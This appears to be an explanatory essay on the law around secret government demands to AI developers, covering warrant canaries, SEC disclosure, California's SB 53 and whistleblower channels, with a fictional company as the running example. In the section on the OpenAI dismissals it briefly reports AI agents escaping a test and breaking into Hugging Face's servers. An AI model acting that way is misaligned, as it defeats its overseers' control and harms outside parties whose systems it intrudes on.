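> Government officials asked Tern twice to stop or pause research. Compliance was voluntary both times, and we agreed to one request for 30 days and the other for 60. This count leaves out requests under classified contracts and any that the law forbids us to disclose.

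The last sentence has to appear in every report, even when there was nothing to leave out. Otherwise, its appearance would reveal that something had been left out.

### Twitter's attempt to publish exact numbers

Before 2014, the government treated even the total number of demands as classified. That year, after Edward Snowden's leaks, it let Facebook, Google, LinkedIn, Microsoft and Yahoo publish their totals in broad ranges. Congress wrote an expanded version of those terms into law the following year.

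Twitter wanted to disclose more about the demands it received, and in April 2014 it sent the FBI a two-page draft covering the second half of 2013. According to the Ninth Circuit's opinion in *Twitter, Inc. v. Garland* (2023), the draft included the actual numbers, including zero where that was true, and narrower ranges such as 1–99 and 1–24. A range that starts at one shows that the company has received at least one demand.

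The FBI replied that the details were classified. It would let Twitter say that surveillance affected "only an infinitesimally small percentage" of its users, but not give a figure. Twitter sued that October.

The trial judge at first found the government's evidence insufficient and told it to proceed with security clearances for two of Twitter's outside lawyers. One of them, Lee Rubin, passed the background check, but the FBI still refused to show Rubin the evidence, saying that helping a private company sue the government does not serve a "governmental function". The government then gave the judge a more detailed secret declaration and won.

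The Ninth Circuit upheld that result in March 2023, applying the same strict test it had used in 2017 for gags on national security letters. Jay Tabb, a senior FBI official, had argued that exact counts over time would show whether investigators were paying more attention to a service and whether they were collecting messages or only records. Terrorists and foreign spies could then move to a service the FBI wasn't watching, he said. He also argued that if Twitter published such figures, other companies would follow, and their combined figures would reveal the overall pattern of surveillance.

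Tabb's argument is strong for a small service, where a change from zero to one might warn the only suspect who uses it. It is weaker for old totals from a company with hundreds of millions of users, and Twitter's figures were more than nine years old by the time of the ruling. EFF, which had supported Twitter in court, called the decision a "new low in judicial deference" to claims of secrecy. The judges acknowledged that their analysis depended mainly on classified material, which Twitter's lawyers had no chance to answer. One of the three, Judge VanDyke, thought the unclassified declaration was enough by itself. That would have been a better basis for the ruling, since outsiders can read the declaration and disagree with it.

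The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on January 8, 2024, according to SCOTUSblog's *X Corp. v. Garland*. (Twitter had become X by then.) An AI developer that has received national security demands should therefore assume that it can't publish an exact count. It also can't say that it received none of one kind if it received some of another. It could try to show that its circumstances are different, but Tabb's point about other companies following would still apply. It may do better to ask the government for permission, because section 1874 lets the two agree on another format.

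### Warrant canaries

A company that has never received a secret demand can say so, because it is not "subject to a nondisclosure requirement" and section 1874 therefore does not cover it.

That freedom makes a warrant canary possible. The company regularly publishes a statement, perhaps every three months, that it has received no secret orders. If it receives one, it stops publishing the statement, and attentive readers can infer why. The name comes from the canaries miners took underground, whose collapse warned of poisonous gas.

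Supporters argue that a gag order can forbid a company to speak but can't force it to lie. In *Wooley v. Maynard* (1977) the Supreme Court held that New Hampshire could not punish a driver for covering up the state motto on his license plate. If a state can't force a person to display a motto he dislikes, it seems even less likely that the FBI can make a company repeat a statement that has become false.

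No American court has publicly ruled on this, and there are good reasons for doubt. A gag order forbids disclosure, and a company's silence discloses something if the company and its readers understand in advance what it means. Moxie Marlinspike, who created the messaging app Signal, has said that the lawyers he consulted expected dropping a canary to have the same legal consequences as announcing the order. A judge might not need to compel the company to lie, and could instead punish it for having set up the signal. The canary is still easier to defend than the coded payments Israel reportedly asked of Google and Amazon, because the company doesn't have to do anything when the order comes. Some countries have legislated against canaries. In 2015, Australia made it a crime to reveal that a warrant for a journalist's phone and internet records exists, or that one doesn't.

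The canaries that have vanished were hard to interpret.

- **Apple** wrote in November 2013 that it had never received an order under section 215 of the Patriot Act. The sentence was missing from its reports the next year. An order may have arrived, or Apple's lawyers may have decided that the government's new rules on ranges no longer allowed the statement.
- **Reddit** dropped a similar sentence in March 2016. Its chief executive, Steve Huffman, told users that he had been advised not to say anything one way or the other.
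- **Riseup**, an email service for activists, let its canary lapse in late 2016, and some users feared mass surveillance. In February 2017 it explained that it had received two sealed FBI warrants, both from investigations of online extortion.

A warrant canary usually works only once. After the first demand arrives, the company can't truthfully repeat its statement that it has received none, so readers don't learn about later demands. If a lawyer forgets to renew the statement on time, readers will be as alarmed as if the company had received a secret order.

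A canary about changes to a model would be much harder to word. "We have never received a national security letter" refers to one kind of document, and the general counsel knows whether the company has received one. If Tern wrote "No government has asked us to change our model", the statement would be false almost at once, because officials who test models before release suggest fixes, regulators send comments and military customers ask for fewer refusals. Tern would then have to withdraw its canary over a harmless request.

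A company could make a narrower statement, such as "No government has used a legal power to make us secretly change what our public model refuses to do." This would not cover informal requests, which are more common in the known cases, or any version built for a classified network. Whoever signs the statement must also know that it is true, but in a large company the few engineers who made such a change might be forbidden to tell the signer.

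More simply, Tern could publish every significant change to what its public model refuses, whatever the reason. Users would learn what they most need to know, and the list wouldn't point to a government order because it would also include changes Tern made for its own reasons. A gag that covered the change itself could still prevent Tern from publishing it.

### What investors must hear

A company that wants to sell shares to the public in the United States must file a registration statement describing the main risks of buying them, and must file regular reports afterward. The usual test for disclosure is whether a fact is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. For an event that may not happen, courts consider both how likely it is and how much it would matter.

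A demand for one user's records would rarely meet that test, but an order that takes the company's best product off the market would. That is presumably why Nvidia told investors about its export letter in 2022.

Rule 10b-5, the main ban on securities fraud, also protects people who buy shares in a private company, including its own staff. In *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that silence alone doesn't break this rule but a half-truth can. A registration statement carries more risk for the company, because investors can sue if it leaves out a material fact that disclosure rules required, and they don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them.

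Companies are most likely to mislead investors by describing something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit let part of a lawsuit against Google's parent, Alphabet, go ahead because Alphabet had discovered a privacy flaw in its Google+ social network and then told investors that its risks had not materially changed. By the same logic, a company would mislead investors by writing that "officials may ask us to delay a model" if officials already had and the delay was large enough to matter.

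Two Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules, Rule 171 for registration statements and Rule 0-6 for later reports, forbid companies to put classified information in their filings. The company must first show the material to the responsible agency. If it leaves something out, it must file a statement from the agency that the information is classified or that a decision on its classification is pending, so a careful reader may learn that something is missing.

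Section 13(b)(3) of the Securities Exchange Act excuses a company only from the duty to keep accurate books and accounting controls, and only when the company is cooperating on a national security matter under a specific written directive from the head of an agency, issued with the President's authority. Some people read the section more broadly, as permission to hide secret work from investors, but it does not allow a company to tell them something false. The directive lapses after a year unless the agency renews it, and the agency must send the congressional intelligence committees an annual summary. President Bush gave the Director of National Intelligence authority to issue these directives in May 2006, the same month USA Today reported that phone companies were giving call records to the NSA, though nobody has shown that the two were connected.

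Neither exemption helps a company that has quietly agreed to an unclassified, informal request.

Suppose Tern is preparing to sell shares in September 2027, and its draft prospectus promises a new model in November. In August an agency persuades Tern to wait until March, for classified reasons. Tern can't disclose the reasons, but it must remove the November date. It should ask the agency whether it may publish the new date, since "we expect to launch no earlier than March" reveals very little. If the agency refuses and the delay would affect the share price, Tern should postpone the sale. The rule against trading on secrets, which the Qwest case applied to a chief executive, also applies to a company selling its own shares.

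### Anthropic's filing

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the SEC on October 26. The company warns in its prospectus that government actions and attitudes toward it could reduce its revenue, disrupt its business and damage its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). In *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, Stanciuc (2026) quotes a warning that the company's views on safety could bring "disproportionate regulatory action". Nolan (2026) highlights the Pentagon as one of the risk factors in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

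Investors had reason to want these warnings. Four days after the Commerce letter in June, Fortune (2026) wrote that investors had to consider whether a valuation of nearly $1 trillion allowed for a government willing to switch off Anthropic's flagship product overnight. But the Pentagon blacklisting and the Commerce order were already public. The warnings help investors judge how much an open fight could cost, and are less useful for judging requests the company quietly accepts.

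The reported pause in code-breaking research may have overlapped with Anthropic's S-1 filing. From what is publicly known, the pause was probably too small to be material. It reportedly affected only one branch of mathematics, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says the company has $131 billion on hand. But investors would plainly want to know about a wider request, such as one to slow Anthropic's work on using AI to improve AI. Mowshowitz reads the filing as saying that this work is Anthropic's core plan, and that the company will lose to rivals if the plan fails.

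Investors would also want to know the undisclosed terms of the promises Anthropic made to Commerce in June, since breaking those promises could bring back the license requirement.

### California's SB 53

Securities law protects people who buy shares, while a few newer laws require AI developers to inform the public. The most important in the United States is California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It followed *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which advised the state to "trust but verify" what developers say, partly by making them publish more.

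The law applies to developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power, and its strictest requirements apply to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. If they materially change the framework, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. When they release a new or substantially modified model, they must publish a report that includes a summary of their risk assessments. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

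SB 53 doesn't require a company to reveal a government demand, but a demand can trigger one of the law's reporting duties. The law treats a model as deployed once the company makes it available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. Giving the NSA a model to test before release therefore isn't deployment. A developer that sells an agency a version retrained to refuse fewer requests has arguably deployed it, and may have to publish a report on that version if the retraining is substantial.

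The developer can redact the report where necessary to protect national security, public safety, its own cybersecurity or its trade secrets, or to comply with another law. It must then describe "the character and justification" of each redaction, as far as the reason for redacting allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years. For example, Tern could write, "We have removed two paragraphs about a government customer for national security reasons." It could say less if even that would reveal a secret. This rule is sensible because readers who know that something was removed can ask about it.

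A federal agency can largely avoid SB 53's reporting rule through its contract with a developer, because the law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of such a contract. An agency that wants no report on its version of a model can try to write that into the agreement. If it succeeds, there would be no published report, and so no redactions to show the public that something was withheld.

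Developers must also send California's emergency services office a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risks from their own internal use of models. The public doesn't get these summaries. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points out that the law doesn't specify what information about internal use developers should disclose. It suggests publishing redacted summaries and giving the sensitive details to regulators and trusted outsiders. Its list of useful disclosures includes who can use an internal model and which uses are forbidden, but has no entry for changes or delays that a government requested, though a developer could easily add one.

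SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about whether they follow their own framework. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. Suppose Tern promises in its framework that its safety team tests every version before anyone uses it, and then an agency receives a version that the team never saw. Tern can redact the details of that version, but it can't leave a false promise in the framework. It must either have someone with a clearance test the version or rewrite the promise and publish a reason within 30 days. Tern could write, "We now supply some versions that our main safety team does not test," which would be true and probably wouldn't reveal anything classified.

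## Raising a concern about a secret demand

An employee who thinks a secret demand is unlawful or dangerous needs to know whom they may lawfully tell and whether the law protects their job if they do. Lawful disclosures are often unprotected. For example, an engineer on an NSA contract can usually report an unclassified concern to the company's ethics hotline without breaking any law, but no federal whistleblower statute clearly bars the company from firing the engineer for it.

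Whistleblower laws protect employees from retaliation for certain reports, called protected disclosures. Under most of these laws, an employee can be wrong as long as the belief was reasonable. But the report has to concern a kind of wrongdoing listed in the law and go to a listed recipient, so an honest person who tells the wrong office may have no protection.

### Where a concern can go

| Channel | Who may use it | Can classified details go there? | Protection in the United States |
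|---|---|---|---|
| Company hotline | Staff, and often contractors | Only if the person answering is cleared for that work and the system is approved | Contractor laws and California law may apply; weak for intelligence work |
| General counsel | Staff | Only to a cleared lawyer with a need-to-know | Much the same as for the hotline |
| Board | Anyone, though directors need not reply | Only to cleared directors with a need-to-know | Uncertain, since most of the laws don't name directors |
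| Agency inspector general, the agency's internal watchdog | Anyone | Yes, by a secure route | Contractor laws, or the intelligence contractor law |
| Inspector General of the Intelligence Community | Mainly staff and contractors of intelligence agencies | Yes, by a secure route | Intelligence contractor law |
| Congressional committees | Anyone | The intelligence committees, by a secure route and normally through an inspector general first | Contractor laws cover any member; the intelligence contractor law covers only the intelligence committees |
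| State attorney general | Anyone | No | California law, for some reports |
| Press | Anyone | No | Usually none, and possible prosecution |

The first message should contain nothing secret. An engineer can write to an inspector general, "I work on a classified contract and want to report a possible violation to someone cleared to hear it", and then wait for instructions. The engineer shouldn't copy files as proof. Inspectors general can get the documents themselves, and taking classified documents out of an approved system can be a crime even if the engineer means to give them to an investigator.

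The general counsel represents the company and may tell the executive who agreed to the demand what an employee has said. Employees who want advice about their position need their own lawyer. That lawyer can hear unclassified facts immediately but needs a security clearance and the agency's agreement to hear classified ones.

The gag on national security letters lets an employee consult a lawyer, but its exceptions don't mention inspectors general or Congress. An engineer who thinks the FBI has asked for records it isn't entitled to should therefore start with a lawyer. The lawyer can ask the FBI for permission to approach the Justice Department's inspector general, or press the company to go to court.

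### The contractor laws and the intelligence exception

Two very similar statutes protect people who work for federal contractors. Section 4701 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code covers Defense Department and NASA contracts, and section 4712 of Title 41 covers most other agencies. An employee can report gross mismanagement or waste, an abuse of authority or a violation of law connected with a federal contract, or a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". They can report it to a member of Congress, an inspector general, the officials who manage the contract, law enforcement, or someone at the company whose job is to handle misconduct.

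If the company punishes an employee for such a report, the employee has three years to complain to the agency's inspector general. The agency can then order the company to reinstate the employee and pay lost wages. If the agency refuses, or hasn't decided after 210 days, the employee can sue in federal court.

These laws work best when the demand arises under a contract. If an official phones a developer and asks it to stop some research, the request may be an abuse of authority, but it isn't connected with a contract, so the employee would have to argue that it endangers public health or safety. It is also unclear whether these laws cover the "other transaction agreements" that the Pentagon used for its 2025 AI awards, so an employee's lawyer should check which kind of agreement the company signed.

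Neither statute protects employees of an intelligence agency's contractor if their report relates to an intelligence agency's activity, or if they discovered the problem while working for such an agency. The NSA is part of the Defense Department but also belongs to the intelligence community, so section 4701 doesn't protect an engineer who reports that the NSA is misusing a model, though it fully protects one who reports the same misuse by an Army supply office.

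Since 2018, section 3234 of Title 50 has forbidden reprisals against employees of intelligence contractors who lawfully report a violation of federal law, gross mismanagement, gross waste, an abuse of authority or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The protection covers reports to the Director of National Intelligence, the inspector general of the agency or of the intelligence community, supervisors in the employee's direct chain of command, agency supervisors responsible for the subject, and the congressional intelligence committees. The list doesn't include an ethics hotline, other members of Congress or a state official.

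A separate procedure lets these employees send Congress classified information about an "urgent concern", such as a serious violation of law in an intelligence activity. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint is credible, and the agency head then has seven days to forward it to the intelligence committees. If the inspector general doesn't find it credible, the employee may still contact the committees, but must first notify the agency head and follow directions for contacting the committees securely. A disagreement about policy isn't an urgent concern, so an engineer who thinks a lawful program is unwise can't use this procedure.

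The main weakness of section 3234 is enforcement. Congress left that to the President and gave employees no right to sue. A panel of inspectors general can review a case and recommend a remedy, but the agency head decides, and the agency doesn't employ the engineer. Another law forbids agencies to take away a contractor employee's security clearance in retaliation, but the employee can again appeal only inside the government. Losing a clearance usually means losing the job, and courts generally refuse to review an agency's judgment about who is trustworthy.

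The Senate passed the Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act on May 21, 2026. The text in congress.wiki's *Record* (2026) would delete both intelligence exceptions and protect people who refuse an order to break the law. Under current law, a company may have an excuse for punishing an employee if an official with the necessary authority ordered it. The bill would deny every official the authority to request such punishment. This matters for secret demands because the agency that made the demand may be the one that wants the employee removed.

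The House unanimously passed its own version on July 20, according to the National Whistleblower Center (2026). But the House bill leaves out intelligence contractors, and the two chambers still had to settle their differences, FedManager reported in *Congress Approves Expanded Whistleblower Protections for Federal Contractors*. If the House version becomes law, the stronger protections still won't cover staff on an NSA contract.

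### SB 53 and the federal AI bill

California's SB 53 protects employees of frontier AI developers if their job includes assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. The developer may not punish them for reporting that it has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. This protection covers reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above them, or a colleague with power to investigate. It doesn't cover independent contractors or most engineers and sales staff.

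The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports. They must give the person who made a report monthly updates and inform officers and directors at least quarterly, except any whom the report accuses. An anonymous web form is still unsuitable for classified information, and the company should say so at the top of the form.

A catastrophic risk means one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) criticizes that threshold as much higher than the "substantial and specific" danger in federal law. The definition also excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government", a less noticed provision that may matter more for secret demands. An employee who fears a military use of a model would have to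 worry about whether that use is lawful, which secrecy often prevents them from finding out.

California's general whistleblower law covers all employees who reasonably believe that the company is breaking a state or federal law and report it to a government agency or a manager. The suspected violation doesn't have to involve a catastrophe.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect AI employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. Current and former employees could claim remedies including reinstatement, back pay and damages, according to a release from Grassley's office carried by Capitol Releases. The bill went to the Senate's health and labor committee. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections,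 which also covered contractors, as an amendment to the annual defense bill, according to Sayidali and colleagues. A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, contains its own version of the protections.

All three were still proposals in August, and Congress was still working on the defense bill in December. An employee would need to check whether any of them has become law before relying on it. Even if one has, the criminal laws on secrets would still apply to anyone who gave classified details to someone not authorized to receive them.

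### Britain and the European Union

British law protects workers who report a crime, a breach of a legal duty, a danger to health and safety, or a cover-up, if they reasonably believe the report is in the public interest. This applies even if the wrongdoing happened abroad and is governed by foreign law. But a worker who commits a crime by making the report gets no protection, and the law doesn't apply to employment "for the purposes of" MI5, MI6 or GCHQ.

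Oddly, the first exclusion might not apply to a worker who reveals one of the secret notices that British ministers give to companies. Revealing such a notice isn't in itself a crime, so the worker might still qualify for protection as a whistleblower, though the government could still get an injunction. Telling the Investigatory Powers Commissioner is much safer, because the law lifts other secrecy duties for people who give the commissioner information relevant to the commissioner's work.

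The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 covers more people, including the self-employed, job applicants and former staff. It can protect someone who goes to the press if official channels have failed to act in time or the public faces an imminent danger. The EU's AI Act extends these protections to people who report breaches of that act. But the directive doesn't override EU or national law on classified information, and the AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. An engineer in Paris who has strong rights when reporting an unsafe chatbot may therefore have very few when reporting a secret military version of it.

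### The criminal risk of going public

In the United States, the Espionage Act makes it a crime to willfully give national defense information to someone not entitled to receive it. Another statute covers classified information about codes and communications intelligence, which includes much of what an AI developer might learn from the NSA. Under that statute, prosecutors don't have to prove that the disclosure could cause harm. Each law carries up to ten years in prison, and courts haven't accepted the defense that the public needed to know. Reality Winner, who worked for an NSA contractor, was sentenced in 2018 to five years and three months for mailing a news site one report about Russian election hacking.

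The Espionage Act also applies to people without clearances. In 2005 prosecutors charged two uncleared lobbyists with passing on secrets they had heard from officials. The government dropped the case in 2009, after the judge's rulings made it harder to prove what the lobbyists had known and intended. Mark Klein, the uncleared AT&T technician, gave reporters and lawyers documents about the NSA's secret room, and the government never charged him. These outcomes suggest that an uncleared employee is unlikely to be prosecuted, but the risk remains, especially if an official has told the employee that a fact is secret.

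Britain's Official Secrets Act 1989 applies to government contractors as well as officials and carries a maximum sentence of two years in prison. Prosecutors usually have to show that a contractor's disclosure was damaging, though not if it revealed certain information about interception. The House of Lords held in 2002 that the act has no public interest defense. In 2020 the Law Commission, which advises Parliament on reform, recommended adding one and appointing an independent commissioner to hear complaints. Parliament passed the National Security Act in 2023 without either.

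### Three people with the same worry

Suppose a fictional company, Tern, supplies its model to the NSA under a classified contract. The NSA asks for a version that will build profiles of named people from bulk phone location data, which Tern's public model refuses to do. GCHQ orders the same version through Tern's London subsidiary. Three people who work on Tern's models begin to fear that the agencies will use it on people they have no legal power to watch.

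**The cleared engineer** works in San Francisco and has seen American phone numbers in the NSA's test data. That might be a violation, or the NSA might have a court order that the engineer has no need to see. Either way, the engineer can report it to the NSA's inspector general, and section 3234 forbids Tern from retaliating.

The engineer can lose that protection by telling someone else. Describing the data to Tern's head of safety, who has no clearance, would break the engineer's nondisclosure agreement with the government. Telling a cleared ethics officer at Tern may be lawful, but section 3234 doesn't clearly cover that conversation because the officer isn't in the engineer's chain of command. If Tern fires the engineer after a proper report to the inspector general, the engineer can't sue under section 3234. The engineer could try a claim under California law, but the government might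 ask the court to dismiss it to protect state secrets, as it did in the AT&T case.

The safety researcher has no clearance and hasn't seen the request. The researcher finds a model in Tern's storage that nobody on the safety team has tested and that answers 94% of the profiling prompts the public model refuses. Two colleagues who used to work on refusals have just moved to a locked room. The researcher guesses from this what the request was.

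Whether the law protects the researcher depends heavily on what they write. "I think the NSA is spying on Americans" is a guess about an intelligence activity. SB 53 probably doesn't cover it, since this kind of surveillance doesn't threaten to kill 50 people. The federal contractor laws exclude it, even though the researcher has never worked on the NSA contract. California's general law would apply only if the researcher had reasonable grounds to suspect a crime or other violation, and a locked room is weak evidence of one.

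A better report would say that Tern has supplied a model its safety team never tested, although its published framework promises that it tests every version. The researcher can show this if Tern's records confirm that a customer has the model. It is also a possible breach of SB 53, so the researcher would be protected when reporting it to a manager or the state attorney general. But this report leaves out the surveillance, which was the researcher's real concern. A manager could fix the reported problem by rewriting the framework, without changing the NSA's version.

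The researcher shouldn't ask the two colleagues to confirm the guess. If one of them did, the researcher would know the secret rather than suspect it, and could tell fewer people.

**The contractor in London** comes from a staffing agency and tests the British version for Tern's subsidiary. British whistleblowing law covers agency workers in most jobs. But if a tribunal decides that this work is employment for the purposes of GCHQ, the contractor has no protection under that law, whatever the report says and whoever receives it. SB 53 doesn't protect the contractor, who isn't Tern's employee.

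The Investigatory Powers Commissioner can lawfully hear the concern if it relates to surveillance that the commissioner oversees. Raising it there keeps the contractor out of court, but Tern can still ask the staffing agency for a replacement next month, and nobody has to give a reason.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, around the start of October 2026. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of a July incident in which its AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to examine the incident independently, and Korbak was METR's technical contact.

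OpenAI said it had fired the three safety researchers for a "breach of trust" after an investigation found that they had broken clear policies on sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct. It didn't publish the details or link the firings to METR (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

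The three give a different account. Korbak said that OpenAI gave the reason orally, not in writing, and that it was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that the company was still writing its policies for the investigation while it was under way, and that Korbak tried to follow them as they stood.

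Their accounts of the other two cases don't involve METR. Balesni was working with other companies on keeping AI models' reasoning open to monitoring, and says he removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Wang had been given access to an executive's email for recruiting. According to the letter, she asked the IT department to remove the access when she no longer needed it, but it didn't, and when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes. The three also deny leaking to The Information. They mention rumors about a shared board-level memo, which they say OpenAI never raised with them.

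Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish without revealing more sensitive information or risking a lawsuit. But if it gave Korbak no written explanation, he had little to respond to, and his former colleagues had no way to learn which conversations with METR were not allowed.

Neither account mentions a government demand, so the case isn't evidence that OpenAI punished anyone for objecting to one. It is still relevant to secret demands because employees may see an outside evaluator as a natural place to take a safety concern, and some companies encourage staff to work closely with one. Organizations like METR, which is neither a government body nor part of OpenAI's management, are not among the recipients listed in the contractor laws, section 3234 or SB 53. An employee who told an evaluator about a secret demand would need the company's permission,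 and the government's too if any of it was classified.

The researchers asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organizations. Doing so would take little effort and would help even if OpenAI's account of the firings is correct.

### What a company can do

Tern can appoint **a cleared intake officer**, someone outside the classified program with the clearances to hear about it. The agency has to accept that the officer has a need-to-know, so Tern should write this into the contract before work starts. The officer should be able to take a complaint to the board's cleared directors without asking the chief executive. If the engineer has no answer after 14 days, the officer should help them reach the inspector general.

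Section 3234 may not cover reports to this officer, so Tern can promise in its employment contracts not to punish anyone who makes one. An engineer punished anyway could then sue for breach of contract, though secrecy might still make the case hard to prove. Tern's contract with the London staffing agency can include the same promise and require Tern to give a written reason whenever it asks the agency to replace a worker.

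Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that a government-run AI project have a dissent channel that must resolve disputes as well as record them, with a surrogate who argues the case so that the objector can stay anonymous. Tern's intake officer could act as the surrogate. On a project with four cleared engineers, everyone will probably guess who complained, so the officer should warn the engineer of that before arguing the case. It would also help if the officer interviewed all four every few months, so that a meeting with the officer wouldn't suggest that someone had complained.

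**A cleared outside lawyer** works for staff, not for Tern. Tern can pay through a fixed fund without learning who used it. Getting the lawyer access is difficult, because an agency might say that helping an engineer complain serves no governmental function, the reason the FBI gave for refusing access to Twitter's lawyer. Tern has the most bargaining power before it signs the contract, when it can ask the agency to approve two or three lawyers by name for this purpose.

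**Employment agreements** should state the lawful channels. Many staff know only that they signed something strict. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, which backed down after press coverage. Federal contractors generally may not make staff sign agreements that stop them from reporting waste, fraud or abuse to government investigators. Federal trade secret law also protects people who confidentially give a company's trade secrets to an official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected crime. An employer that leaves this out of its confidentiality agreements gives up some of the damages it could otherwise claim from an employee. Tern's agreement might read:

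> You may report a concern to an inspector general, a member of Congress, a law enforcement agency or a state attorney general, and you may talk to your own lawyer. You don't need our permission, and you don't have to tell us. You may share classified information only with people cleared to receive it, and only by a route the government approves. If you are under a gag order, it may limit whom you can tell, so it is best to ask a lawyer first. If you don't know whether something is classified, it is safest to ask how to report it before you give any details.

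Tern should add a page on outside evaluators that names the employees who may talk to them, the subjects they may discuss, and the person who answers questions the same day. Tern should not discipline an employee for following that person's written answer, even if the answer turns out to be wrong.

Before Tern dismisses anyone who has raised a concern in the past year, a director who took no part in the dispute should read the evidence, and the employee should get the reason in writing and a chance to reply. If part of the reason is classified, a director with a security clearance should read that part, and so should the employee's lawyer, if the lawyer also has a clearance and the agency agrees.
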